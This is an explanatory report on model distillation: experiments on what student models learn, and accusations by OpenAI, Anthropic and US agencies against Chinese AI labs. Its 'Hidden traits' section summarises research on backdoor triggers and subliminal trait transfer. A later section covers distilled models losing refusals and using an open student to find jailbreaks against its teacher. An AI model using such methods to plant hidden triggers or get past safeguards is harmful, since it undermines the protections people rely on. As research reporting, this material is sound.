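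Another of their experiments helps explain the weak result on MATH. They trained the same student on traces from a 7-billion-weight open model, itself one of the R1 distillations. The student scored about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, similar to its scores with GPT, Claude or Gemini as the teacher. If a small open model teaches as well as a much stronger commercial one, the limit lies with the student or the training method. Either a 3-billion-weight model cannot learn to solve competition problems from 5,000 examples, or its training solutions were too short because the setup cut each example off at 2,048 tokens.

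### Narrow skills and agent tasks

Students come closest to frontier models on narrow tasks. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), the task was to predict which parts of a document readers will pay attention to. The student, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, was trained on the combined scores of five commercial frontier models, without any data from human readers. It kept 90% of the combination's advantage over a simple baseline and statistically matched the best of the five models. Running it costs a few hundredths of a cent per document, while the combination needs five paid requests.

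A larger student helped more than extra data. Tripling the amount of teacher data barely changed the score of a simple model built on fixed features of the text. Moving to the 8-billion-weight model and letting it read whole documents raised agreement with the teacher from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 means both rank the parts of a document in the same order. Gudibande and colleagues had also found, with LLaMA, that model size mattered more than extra data.

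Agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions such as searching files or calling other software, are much broader. The experiments with R1 are weak evidence about them, because R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. *ActionOPD* (2026) tests a method that passes on the teacher's choices of action rather than its word-by-word probabilities, so the teacher and student can come from different companies. The students were Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and the teachers were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. After training in two sets of practice environments, the students' average scores on four benchmarks not used in training rose by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points.

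These gains are real but modest compared with those in maths. They are encouraging for distillers because they appeared on unfamiliar benchmarks, which means the students had learned more than the quirks of the practice environments. The better teacher also produced better students, and with either teacher the larger student ended up with a higher average than the smaller one. We can't tell from either trend what would happen with a student 50 times the size.

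### Hidden traits

A teacher can have properties that its owner does not advertise or even know about. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two of these pass to a student. The researchers gave some teachers extra training on a benchmark's questions, and others a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them refuse any request containing a certain trigger. They trained students on the teachers' responses to unrelated everyday instructions, or on number sequences the teachers had generated. The models were small, from 0.6 to about 4 billion weights, and each student came from the same family as its teacher.

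Students did learn about the benchmark from their teachers. Training on the teachers' everyday responses raised the students' average score on GPQA Diamond from 26.3% to 31.1%, and training on numbers raised it to 29.4%. Because any fine-tuning might move the score a little, these gains need to be compared with a control that used an ordinary teacher. After training on everyday responses, the smallest student rose from 26.3% to 31.3% with the benchmark-trained teacher but stayed at 26.3% with the ordinary one. For numbers, the score was 29.8% with the benchmark-trained teacher and 28.3% with the ordinary one, a difference of three questions out of 198, which could easily be chance.

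The result was more convincing on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. After training on numbers, the smallest student scored 47.4% with the ordinary teacher and 56.3% with the benchmark-trained one. The Gemma students' scores hardly changed, but their teacher had not improved from its own training on the benchmark, so there was no gain to transfer.

A teacher model trained on a test's questions can inflate its student's score on that test, even if the student's developer removed every test question from the student's training data. Estimates of how much ability distillation transfers have to allow for this.

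The backdoor, by contrast, did not transfer through text. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of requests that contained the trigger, but students trained on the teachers' text refused about 1%, no more than untrained models. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for the everyday responses refused 57.5% on average and up to 85.5%, although their training data included no examples of the backdoor in use. This is probably because a rule that applies only when a rare trigger appears has almost no effect on ordinary text but slightly changes the probabilities. Customers of a closed model mostly receive text, so distillation would mostly fail to copy this sort of hidden rule.

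Research on subliminal learning by Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave Mansurov and colleagues the idea of using numbers. In the earlier work, a teacher with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generated lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists acquired the trait, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The trait transferred only when the teacher and student shared a base model. A developer that trains its own base model on answers from GPT or Claude does not meet that condition, so traits are unlikely to reach its student this way. A developer that distils from one open-weight model into another of the same family might. The base models may not need to be identical, since Mansurov and colleagues' smaller students gained benchmark knowledge from larger related models.

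### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, among others, has claimed that unauthorised distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. In *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, Wei and Shu (2026) state this more generally, saying that a student may come close to its teacher in capability but remain far from it in stability and control. They offer this as the starting point of a theory and did no experiments. In practice, the claim covers two different failures. The student may not learn the teacher's refusals, or it may lose refusals it already had.

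A student can avoid the first failure by learning to refuse from examples, just as it learns to format lists. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students produced less toxic text as they trained on more ChatGPT data, because the data included ChatGPT's polite refusals.

There is good evidence that distillation can weaken a student's refusals of harmful requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families better at those tasks, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests they had previously refused. The format wrapped around each request during training strongly affected how much the refusals weakened. The experiments fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, so the size of the effect could differ when a developer trains the whole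 model.

Training on a teacher's refusals does not always make a student safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training small models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but the small models became easier to jailbreak after this training. The paper's explanation is that distillation magnified the teacher's few weaknesses. A simpler explanation is that any fine-tuning, even on harmless human-written data, tends to make models refuse less, and that copying the wording of a refusal does not teach a model when to refuse.

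The effect on safety varied among models distilled from R1. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested five of them with an attack that adds text to the end of a harmful request. The attack's success rate against the 70-billion-weight Llama model rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation. Two other students, with 8 and 32 billion weights, became more resistant, and two hardly changed. Some of the students began as raw pretrained models, which have had little or no safety training to lose.

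R1 was also an unsafe teacher. In DeepSeek's own tests, Guo and colleagues found that R1 without external filters gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 26.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An unsafe student of R1 might therefore have lost its own safeguards or copied R1's weakness, and the figures don't show which. R1's rate fell to 4.3% when DeepSeek added its risk-control system, a separate layer that screens requests and answers. A distiller does not get this layer, because it is not part of the model. To the extent that a closed model's safety depends on such filters, its student will be less safe even if distillation copies the model's behavior perfectly.

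The claim is therefore right about the usual outcome, but distillation does not necessarily strip out safeguards. The loss depends largely on what the developer puts in the training data and whether it adds safety training afterwards. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), the researchers kept the student's own refusals of harmful requests in its training data because fine-tuning can otherwise degrade them. They also found that as a student trained on its teacher's harmless answers, the two models represented requests more similarly, and jailbreaks that worked on one became more likely to work on the other. Someone with an open-weight student could therefore use it to look for attacks on the closed model it learned from.

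### From small students to models near the frontier

The labs that companies accuse of distillation build models with hundreds of billions of weights, so results from students with 3 or 8 billion are hard to extrapolate to them. Small students could understate the benefit because they may lack the capacity to absorb what the teacher offers. For example, the teacher in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) was a procedure that calls a model between 3 and 85 times on each problem and explores several branches of a solution. Almost every increase in the number of calls made the teacher better, but its student with 1.7 billion weights showed no clear trend and stayed well below it. Longer training, a different mix of data and adjusting more of the student's weights did not close the gap. A student with 4 billion weights overtook the teacher.

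A researcher who had stopped at 1.7 billion parameters would reasonably have concluded that the skill does not transfer. The weak MATH scores of Allouah and colleagues' student could be misleading in the same way. Google's Flash models also suggest that large students can learn a lot, but Google can use its teachers' full output probabilities, which are unavailable to a rival.

Experiments with small students could also overstate the benefit. Small students start far behind their teachers, and some of their easiest gains come from habits such as writing out the steps. A lab near the frontier has already used its own reinforcement learning to train its model to reason at length. The 1,000 examples that lifted s1 from 26.7% to 50.0% would probably do very little for a model that already scores 75%. Such a lab might still learn a great deal from a rival's answers in areas where its own model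 is weak, but the gain would hardly show up in an average score on a maths test.

These experiments are also limited by what they test. Most use school or competition maths, because a program can check the answers and a few thousand examples are enough. The largest students here, with 32 and 70 billion weights, trained on traces of solving such problems. The evidence on agent tasks, including the software engineering that American agencies accuse Moonshot AI of targeting, comes from much smaller students.

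Cost explains a lot of this. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of Qwen students, trained all the weights of only its two smallest models, because doing the same for the models with 4 and 8 billion weights exceeded the hardware budget. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers could not run reinforcement learning on models more capable than those with 3 billion weights. A decisive test would train one large base model twice, with and without a rival's outputs, then give both versions the same reinforcement learning and compare them on long software tasks. Few groups outside the large AI companies could pay for that, and a company that ran it with a competitor's outputs would have little reason to publish the result.

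## OpenAI's allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou whose founder also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer. It released a general model called V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 rivalled the reasoning models of the leading American companies, and DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for $5.6 million triggered a sell-off in technology shares.

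Suspicions of distillation began with V3, which often identified itself as ChatGPT. After R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen evidence of distillation that it linked to DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken data from OpenAI's API without permission. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models*. Neither he nor the companies published their evidence.

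The allegation became firmer as people repeated it. A year later, the think-tank brief *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (FDD, 2026) described the reported investigation as a claim by both companies that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT.

### The House committee's report

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan committee, published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers and relying on restricted Nvidia chips. It also said DeepSeek was "highly likely" to have used unlawful distillation to create its model.

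American AI companies supplied most of the evidence on distillation. They told the House Select Committee they had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had distilled their models, according to *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* reports that industry leaders said DeepSeek employees used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts.

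OpenAI made the most detailed allegations. An unnamed executive wrote that, according to an internal review, DeepSeek employees had bypassed the guardrails in OpenAI's models "to extract reasoning outputs". OpenAI also said DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data, and had probably generated more training data with open-source models (Claims Journal, 2025). According to Calcalist's *A profound threat*, OpenAI added in the same statement that R1's reasoning structures and phrases resembled the behavior of OpenAI's models.

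The committee's wording was inconsistent. In its press release, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), issued the same day as the report, the committee dropped the "highly likely" and stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained its model on material unlawfully obtained from American models. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, said "we now know" that DeepSeek had exploited American models.

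### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the same committee a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". The company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities that OpenAI and other American labs had developed, and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defenses.

According to NDTV's copy of the Bloomberg story, OpenAI alleged in the memo that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, services that pass requests on and so hide where they come from. It also alleged that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and that networks of unauthorised resellers were selling its services. It is less clear how much of the resellers' business OpenAI attributes to DeepSeek.

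OpenAI also accused organizations other than DeepSeek. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony for the America First Policy Institute, quotes OpenAI's memo as describing similar behavior by "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university labs. OpenAI also reported activity from Russia. Anthropic and US agencies have since made their own claims about DeepSeek.

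The memo describes DeepSeek's activity over the year after R1's release, and Bloomberg understood it as a warning about the company's next generation of models. Requests sent in late 2025 can't have helped train R1, which was released in January of that year. They make it more believable that DeepSeek employees had done something similar earlier, but that is an inference from their later conduct.

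OpenAI had reasons to make its case forcefully. DeepSeek gives away models that compete with products OpenAI charges for, and the memo asked the government to work with industry on defenses. OpenAI's claims could still be true, and it is much better placed than anyone else to know who used its service, but readers have to trust how it selected and interpreted the evidence.

### DeepSeek's account

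DeepSeek did not immediately answer reporters' questions about the House report or the memo. Its fullest reply is in its technical papers. In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed account of R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, and DeepSeek added details about its training data in response to the referees' comments. In its exchanges with them, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

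In the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues write that they pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, "without incorporating any synthetic data". They add that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They also say that they did not intentionally include OpenAI-generated data in the "cooldown" phase of pretraining, and that all the data in that phase was crawled from the web.

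This is a plausible account of how V3 could have picked up model outputs by accident, and it would explain why V3 called itself ChatGPT. But it covers only pretraining. DeepSeek then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the base model into the V3 that people could chat with, and it reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for R1. The statement about web pages and e-books does not apply to that data, so it does not deny that DeepSeek ever trained on purchased outputs.

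DeepSeek's strongest evidence is a separate model called R1-Zero, which it trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone, with no example traces. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the code against tests, and also checked that the response had the required format. Each answer then got a score relative to the other 15:

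$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. Ignoring the reward for format, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The calculation doesn't use text or grades from any other model.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, and the model generated about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

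R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 by returning to the base model and fine-tuning it on a few thousand readable traces before starting reinforcement learning again. According to Guo and colleagues, those traces also came from inside the company. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each problem, software kept the correct and legible ones, and V3 cleaned them up. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked the results.

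The peer review makes this account more credible, but it could not confirm all of it. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models. Scientists who have a model's weights can test what it does, but the weights do not list the documents it was trained on. DeepSeek also released samples of its data, but the rest could contain something else.

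### Whether DeepSeek collected OpenAI's outputs

Politicians and commentators often treat four claims about R1 as one: that DeepSeek collected OpenAI's outputs, that it trained on them, that they were reasoning traces, and that they explain R1's ability. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, which is probably true in some form. OpenAI can see which accounts send requests, how they pay and what they ask. It has twice made the accusation to Congress in writing, with specifics, and DeepSeek's papers do not deny that its employees used OpenAI's service.

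The meaning of "collected" is less clear. OpenAI does not offer its service in China, so a DeepSeek employee who wanted help with ordinary programming would also have to hide their location. Developers routinely use automated code to compare rivals' models with their own. The number and content of the requests would distinguish these innocent uses from distillation, but OpenAI has not published either.

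Estimates of the scale also differ. The House committee heard about dozens of accounts, while Mahmood says DeepSeek probably used "a few accounts" to create a few thousand samples. He cites DeepSeek's R1 paper for the samples, but the paper attributes the few thousand traces it describes to R1-Zero, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek took anything from OpenAI.

An independent auditor could settle this claim without DeepSeek's cooperation. OpenAI would have to show the auditor the account records that link the users to DeepSeek, the dates and number of their requests, the models they used and a sample of their prompts. The dates matter most for R1, because only requests made before its release could have contributed to it.

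### Whether it trained on them

DeepSeek says that some OpenAI text reached its training data. The dispute is about whether the company put it there on purpose. The public evidence for that is mostly resemblance, such as V3's use of the name ChatGPT and the phrases OpenAI recognised in R1, and both could come from the web. Resemblance can also suggest more than one source. FDD notes that after DeepSeek updated R1 in 2025, some developers accused it of copying Google's Gemini.

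OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek used its models to grade responses and filter data is more informative, because it describes a purpose. It also conflicts with DeepSeek's account of R1. Guo and colleagues say they trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by V3. V3 compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and they kept only the pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek's older V2.5 model helped write tests for programming problems. Either one company is wrong or they are describing different work. For example, OpenAI could have seen DeepSeek preparing the fine-tuning data for V3.

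OpenAI could use its own logs and R1's public weights to test whether R1 was trained on its models' responses. It could take the responses it sent to the suspected accounts, have the same model write new responses to the same prompts, and measure the probability R1 assigns to each set. If R1 was trained on the logged responses, it should on average assign them a higher probability than the new ones. Accidentally training on OpenAI outputs found online would not produce that difference unless someone had posted the logged responses. A positive result would be much stronger evidence than a list of similar phrases, but a negative result would not clear DeepSeek, which could have rewritten the responses or used the model only as a grader. OpenAI has not published such a test.

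The most direct evidence would be DeepSeek's full fine-tuning data for V3 and R1, with the source of each part, but few developers publish this information.

### Whether they were reasoning traces

This claim matters because a student model learns much more about reasoning from traces than from answers. Before R1 was released, OpenAI's reasoning model was o1, and OpenAI showed customers only a summary of its traces and the final answer. A customer therefore could not have collected o1's raw traces through ordinary use.

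OpenAI has not said what it meant by "reasoning outputs", or how many it thinks DeepSeek obtained. The phrase could mean raw o1 traces that DeepSeek employees somehow got the model to reveal, which would fit the accusation that they circumvented guardrails. It could also mean summaries of those traces, or step-by-step solutions from an ordinary model such as GPT-4o, which writes out its working when a user asks. Such solutions are useful training data, but they are much shorter than R1's traces and contain less checking and backtracking.

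Outsiders can't easily assess how similar R1's reasoning is to OpenAI's, because anyone can read R1's traces but only OpenAI can compare them with the traces it hides. Two models could also develop similar habits independently, because reinforcement learning rewards both for finding and correcting their mistakes. R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" in its reflections jumped suddenly during training, and DeepSeek presents this as a habit the model developed without examples.

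On the public evidence, a large transfer of o1's raw traces looks unlikely, but DeepSeek may have used some of OpenAI's visible step-by-step answers. OpenAI could narrow this down by stating which model the accounts queried and what kind of output they obtained. If it believes that raw traces leaked, it could let an outside expert compare them with R1's under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them.

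### Whether they explain R1's ability

The claim that R1 owes its ability to OpenAI is the most important of the four and has the weakest support. Even Mahmood, who argues that Chinese AI development rests largely on distillation, concedes that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation campaigns speed up that development.

The table uses DeepSeek's own figures to compare three of its models, all built from the same base model. The middle column shows the base model after training on the few thousand readable traces but before any further reinforcement learning.

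| Test | R1-Zero | Base model plus a few thousand traces | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 43.2% | 39.6% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
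| ArenaHard (chat, with GPT-4 as judge) | 53.6% | 77.0% | 92.3% |

The middle column slightly supports the allegations. Training on a few thousand traces raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, and the s1 experiment also found that a small set of traces can greatly improve a model. If DeepSeek's traces had secretly come from OpenAI, they would explain a good part of R1's performance in maths.

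But R1-Zero reached 77.9% without any example traces, and it beat the finished R1 on the science questions. If DeepSeek trained R1-Zero as it says, it already had a good source of traces and did not need OpenAI's for maths or science. An accuser therefore has to doubt DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero. That account could be false, since nobody outside DeepSeek watched the training. But R1-Zero's weights are public, and the model mixes languages, which one would not expect if it had been trained on OpenAI's polished answers.

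The base model is a more serious complication. Guo and colleagues say that its pretraining data contained a lot of maths and code, and therefore a lot of worked reasoning. In their view, this allowed it to produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. OpenAI's models may have written some of that reasoning, which DeepSeek then collected from the web. Its contribution could be tiny or fairly large, and no published experiment has measured it. To do so, DeepSeek would have to pretrain a second base model without the pages that contain AI-written answers, then repeat the R1-Zero training on it. This would be expensive, since V3's training took about 2.8 million chip-hours.

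In the same report, the House committee also said DeepSeek appeared to use tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. It later obtained records that, according to Bloomberg, show Nvidia helping DeepSeek with R1. DeepSeek could have used both distillation and restricted chips, but the more compute and engineering help it had, the less of R1's ability distillation would explain.

OpenAI's outputs could have contributed more to R1's coding and conversation. R1-Zero was poor at editing code and not especially good at chat, and the finished model improved greatly on both. Guo and colleagues attribute some of the coding improvement to a later round of fine-tuning that added general and software-engineering data. V3's fine-tuning data would have entered at this stage. The chat score also warrants some caution, because GPT-4 was the judge and might have favored a model that had learned to write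 like it. None of this shows that the data came from OpenAI. DeepSeek could answer much of the question by publishing the sources of the V3 data it reused, which would cost far less than another pretraining run.

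## Campaigns alleged against Claude, GPT and Gemini

OpenAI's accusations mainly concerned DeepSeek and included few numbers. During 2026, accusations spread to eight Chinese developers. Anthropic became the main accuser and published counts of the requests it had traced.

In February OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described distillation of their models. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) described the accusation as part of a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee about the three companies' disclosures of "so-called" distillation attacks. Her caution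 about the word "attack" is reasonable, because even by the companies' account the accused labs mostly sent requests to a service and received answers. The companies object to the false identities the labs used and to what they did with the answers.

### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

In a June letter to senators and White House officials, Anthropic accused operators linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI lab, of collecting nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* relies on a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw. The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* puts the number of exchanges at 28.8 million and dates the letter to 10 June.

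Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report dated 10 September, contains the largest numbers. It accuses seven Chinese labs of distillation and gives counts for five.

OpenAI's claims about Moonshot are much vaguer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both blamed firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but it didn't separate the two companies' claims or give a count or dates for OpenAI's. The passages of OpenAI's February memo that others have quoted name DeepSeek and mention several other Chinese providers without identifying them. The more specific claim that Moonshot distilled GPT models comes from the US government.

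In the table, a dash marks a detail that is missing from the accuser's claim or from the press account of it.

| Accuser | Date (2026) | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 February | DeepSeek, other Chinese labs | – | – | – | – |
| Google | February | – | – | 100,000 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 23 February | DeepSeek | – | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three labs | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
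| Anthropic | 23 February | Moonshot | – | over 3.4 million | as above (hundreds) | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| Anthropic | 23 February | MiniMax | – | over 13 million | as above | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Anthropic | 10 June | Alibaba | April–June 2026 | 28.8 million | about 25,000 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | 8 September | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | since late 2024 | "millions" | – | Reasoning, coding, agent tasks, maths, legal work and others |
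| Anthropic | 10 September | Alibaba | May–July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning traces, agent tasks, software engineering |
| Anthropic | 10 September | Moonshot | May–July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day spell | Reasoning traces |
| Anthropic | 10 September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | – | Reasoning traces |
| Anthropic | 10 September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day spell | Reasoning traces, grading, cybersecurity |
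| Anthropic | 10 September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | Coding sessions, grading |
| Anthropic | 10 September | SenseTime, MiniMax | – | – | – | – |

The five September counts add up to about 190 million, a total that Anthropic does not state. The sum is hard to interpret because the counts cover such different periods. Spread over three full months, Alibaba's exchanges average about 1.6 million a day and Moonshot's 250,000. DeepSeek's average about 860,000 a day, roughly half of Alibaba's rate, although its total is only a twelfth as large. At that rate, DeepSeek would have matched its entire February count in a little over four hours.

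The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and June, so they can't be added together. They are also hard to reconcile. The June letter could not have included anything after 10 June, so if Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the later 151 million exchanges happened in the following seven weeks. That is 2.4 million a day, close to the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reported. Alibaba may have stayed near its peak for all seven weeks, but it seems more likely that Anthropic later traced some traffic from May that it had missed. If so, the September figures may not be final either.

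Anthropic had commercial reasons to publicise large numbers. The Next Web notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, and that cheap imitations are a serious risk for a company about to sell shares. Anthropic also asked the government to penalise distillers in the same letter.

### The American agencies' advisory

In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory that names six companies. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. They add that the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.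 The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak, because a company that put a lot of effort into collecting answers may have put far more into pretraining, its own data and its own reinforcement learning. The agencies would have to compare distillation with that other work to show that it is the core.

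Some of the details are also wrong or misleading. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Of the 12, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available when R1 came out in January 2025. At least eight came out later, starting with Claude 3.7 in February 2025, so they could not have contributed to the original R1. Three of those eight came out after the period the agencies give: GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI products, though they resemble several.

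The agencies may have meant the whole R1 and V3 families, since DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of both during 2025. In that case most of the list makes sense and only the end date is wrong. But the list would then give very little evidence about the original R1, the version that shook the stock market. It also leaves out o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 was meant to rival, although OpenAI's complaint to the House committee was about "reasoning outputs".

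The list for Moonshot has problems too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so a developer could download it and train on its answers without deceiving anyone. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, to train Kimi K3. Two days later, Anthropic published its own report and wrote that only one distillation case in it, Zhipu's, involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, a less capable model than Fable. Moonshot could have got Fable's answers some other way, such as by buying them, but neither Anthropic nor the agencies have explained the discrepancy.

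The agencies also call DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The figure omits the cost of all data, along with research, salaries and failed experiments, because DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the chip-hours of V3's final training run by a rental price. Distilled answers are also cheap to buy. Exame (2026), citing Fortune, gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable, so ten billion tokens would cost $500,000, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's figure. If distillation saved DeepSeek a lot of money, the saving came from research and computing it didn't have to do, and the agencies do not estimate that saving.

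The government and Anthropic give closely matching accounts of Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies say that by mid-2026 the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. Anthropic describes a June campaign that targeted Opus 4.8's reasoning. However, the agencies may have relied on what American companies told them, which would make the agreement less persuasive than if they had collected their evidence separately.

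### How the requests reached the models

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese lab needs an intermediary. This is usually a reseller, often called a "transfer station", that opens large numbers of accounts and sells access to them. Anthropic says these resellers use false identities, stolen payment cards, and API keys stolen from legitimate customers. In February it described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. The provider therefore sees many separate accounts, and the network replaces any that the provider bans.

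The agencies also say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which lowers the cost of each request. Software then sends the requests through whichever API, cloud provider or reseller has capacity, and switches routes when a provider blocks one. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved its traffic to another pool when Anthropic banned the first.

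Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days from people who thought they were using Kimi, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who reached its models through certain coding tools, such as Anthropic's own Claude Code. Anthropic believes neither company told its customers. One user, probably a member of the Chinese military, thought the model was Kimi and asked it to analyze surveillance footage of a single person. Another, who thought the model was DeepSeek, exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

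A lab could want this because its customers get better answers and because it collects real questions, which are hard to invent, along with a stronger model's responses. But a lab that paid full price would probably lose money on every request it passed on. Exame gives a price of $0.87 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against the $50 for Fable, and the loss would be likely even if Opus costs much less than Fable. Either the lab valued the data or its customers' satisfaction enough to accept that loss, or it was getting Claude very cheaply through the resellers.

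Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, answered its customers itself and later replayed their saved sessions through Claude to produce training data. Because most of the requests to Claude began as a free trial of one model was ending, Anthropic also suggests that Xiaomi extended the trial to collect more of these sessions. This is a guess from the timing, and companies often offer free trials of new models simply to attract users.

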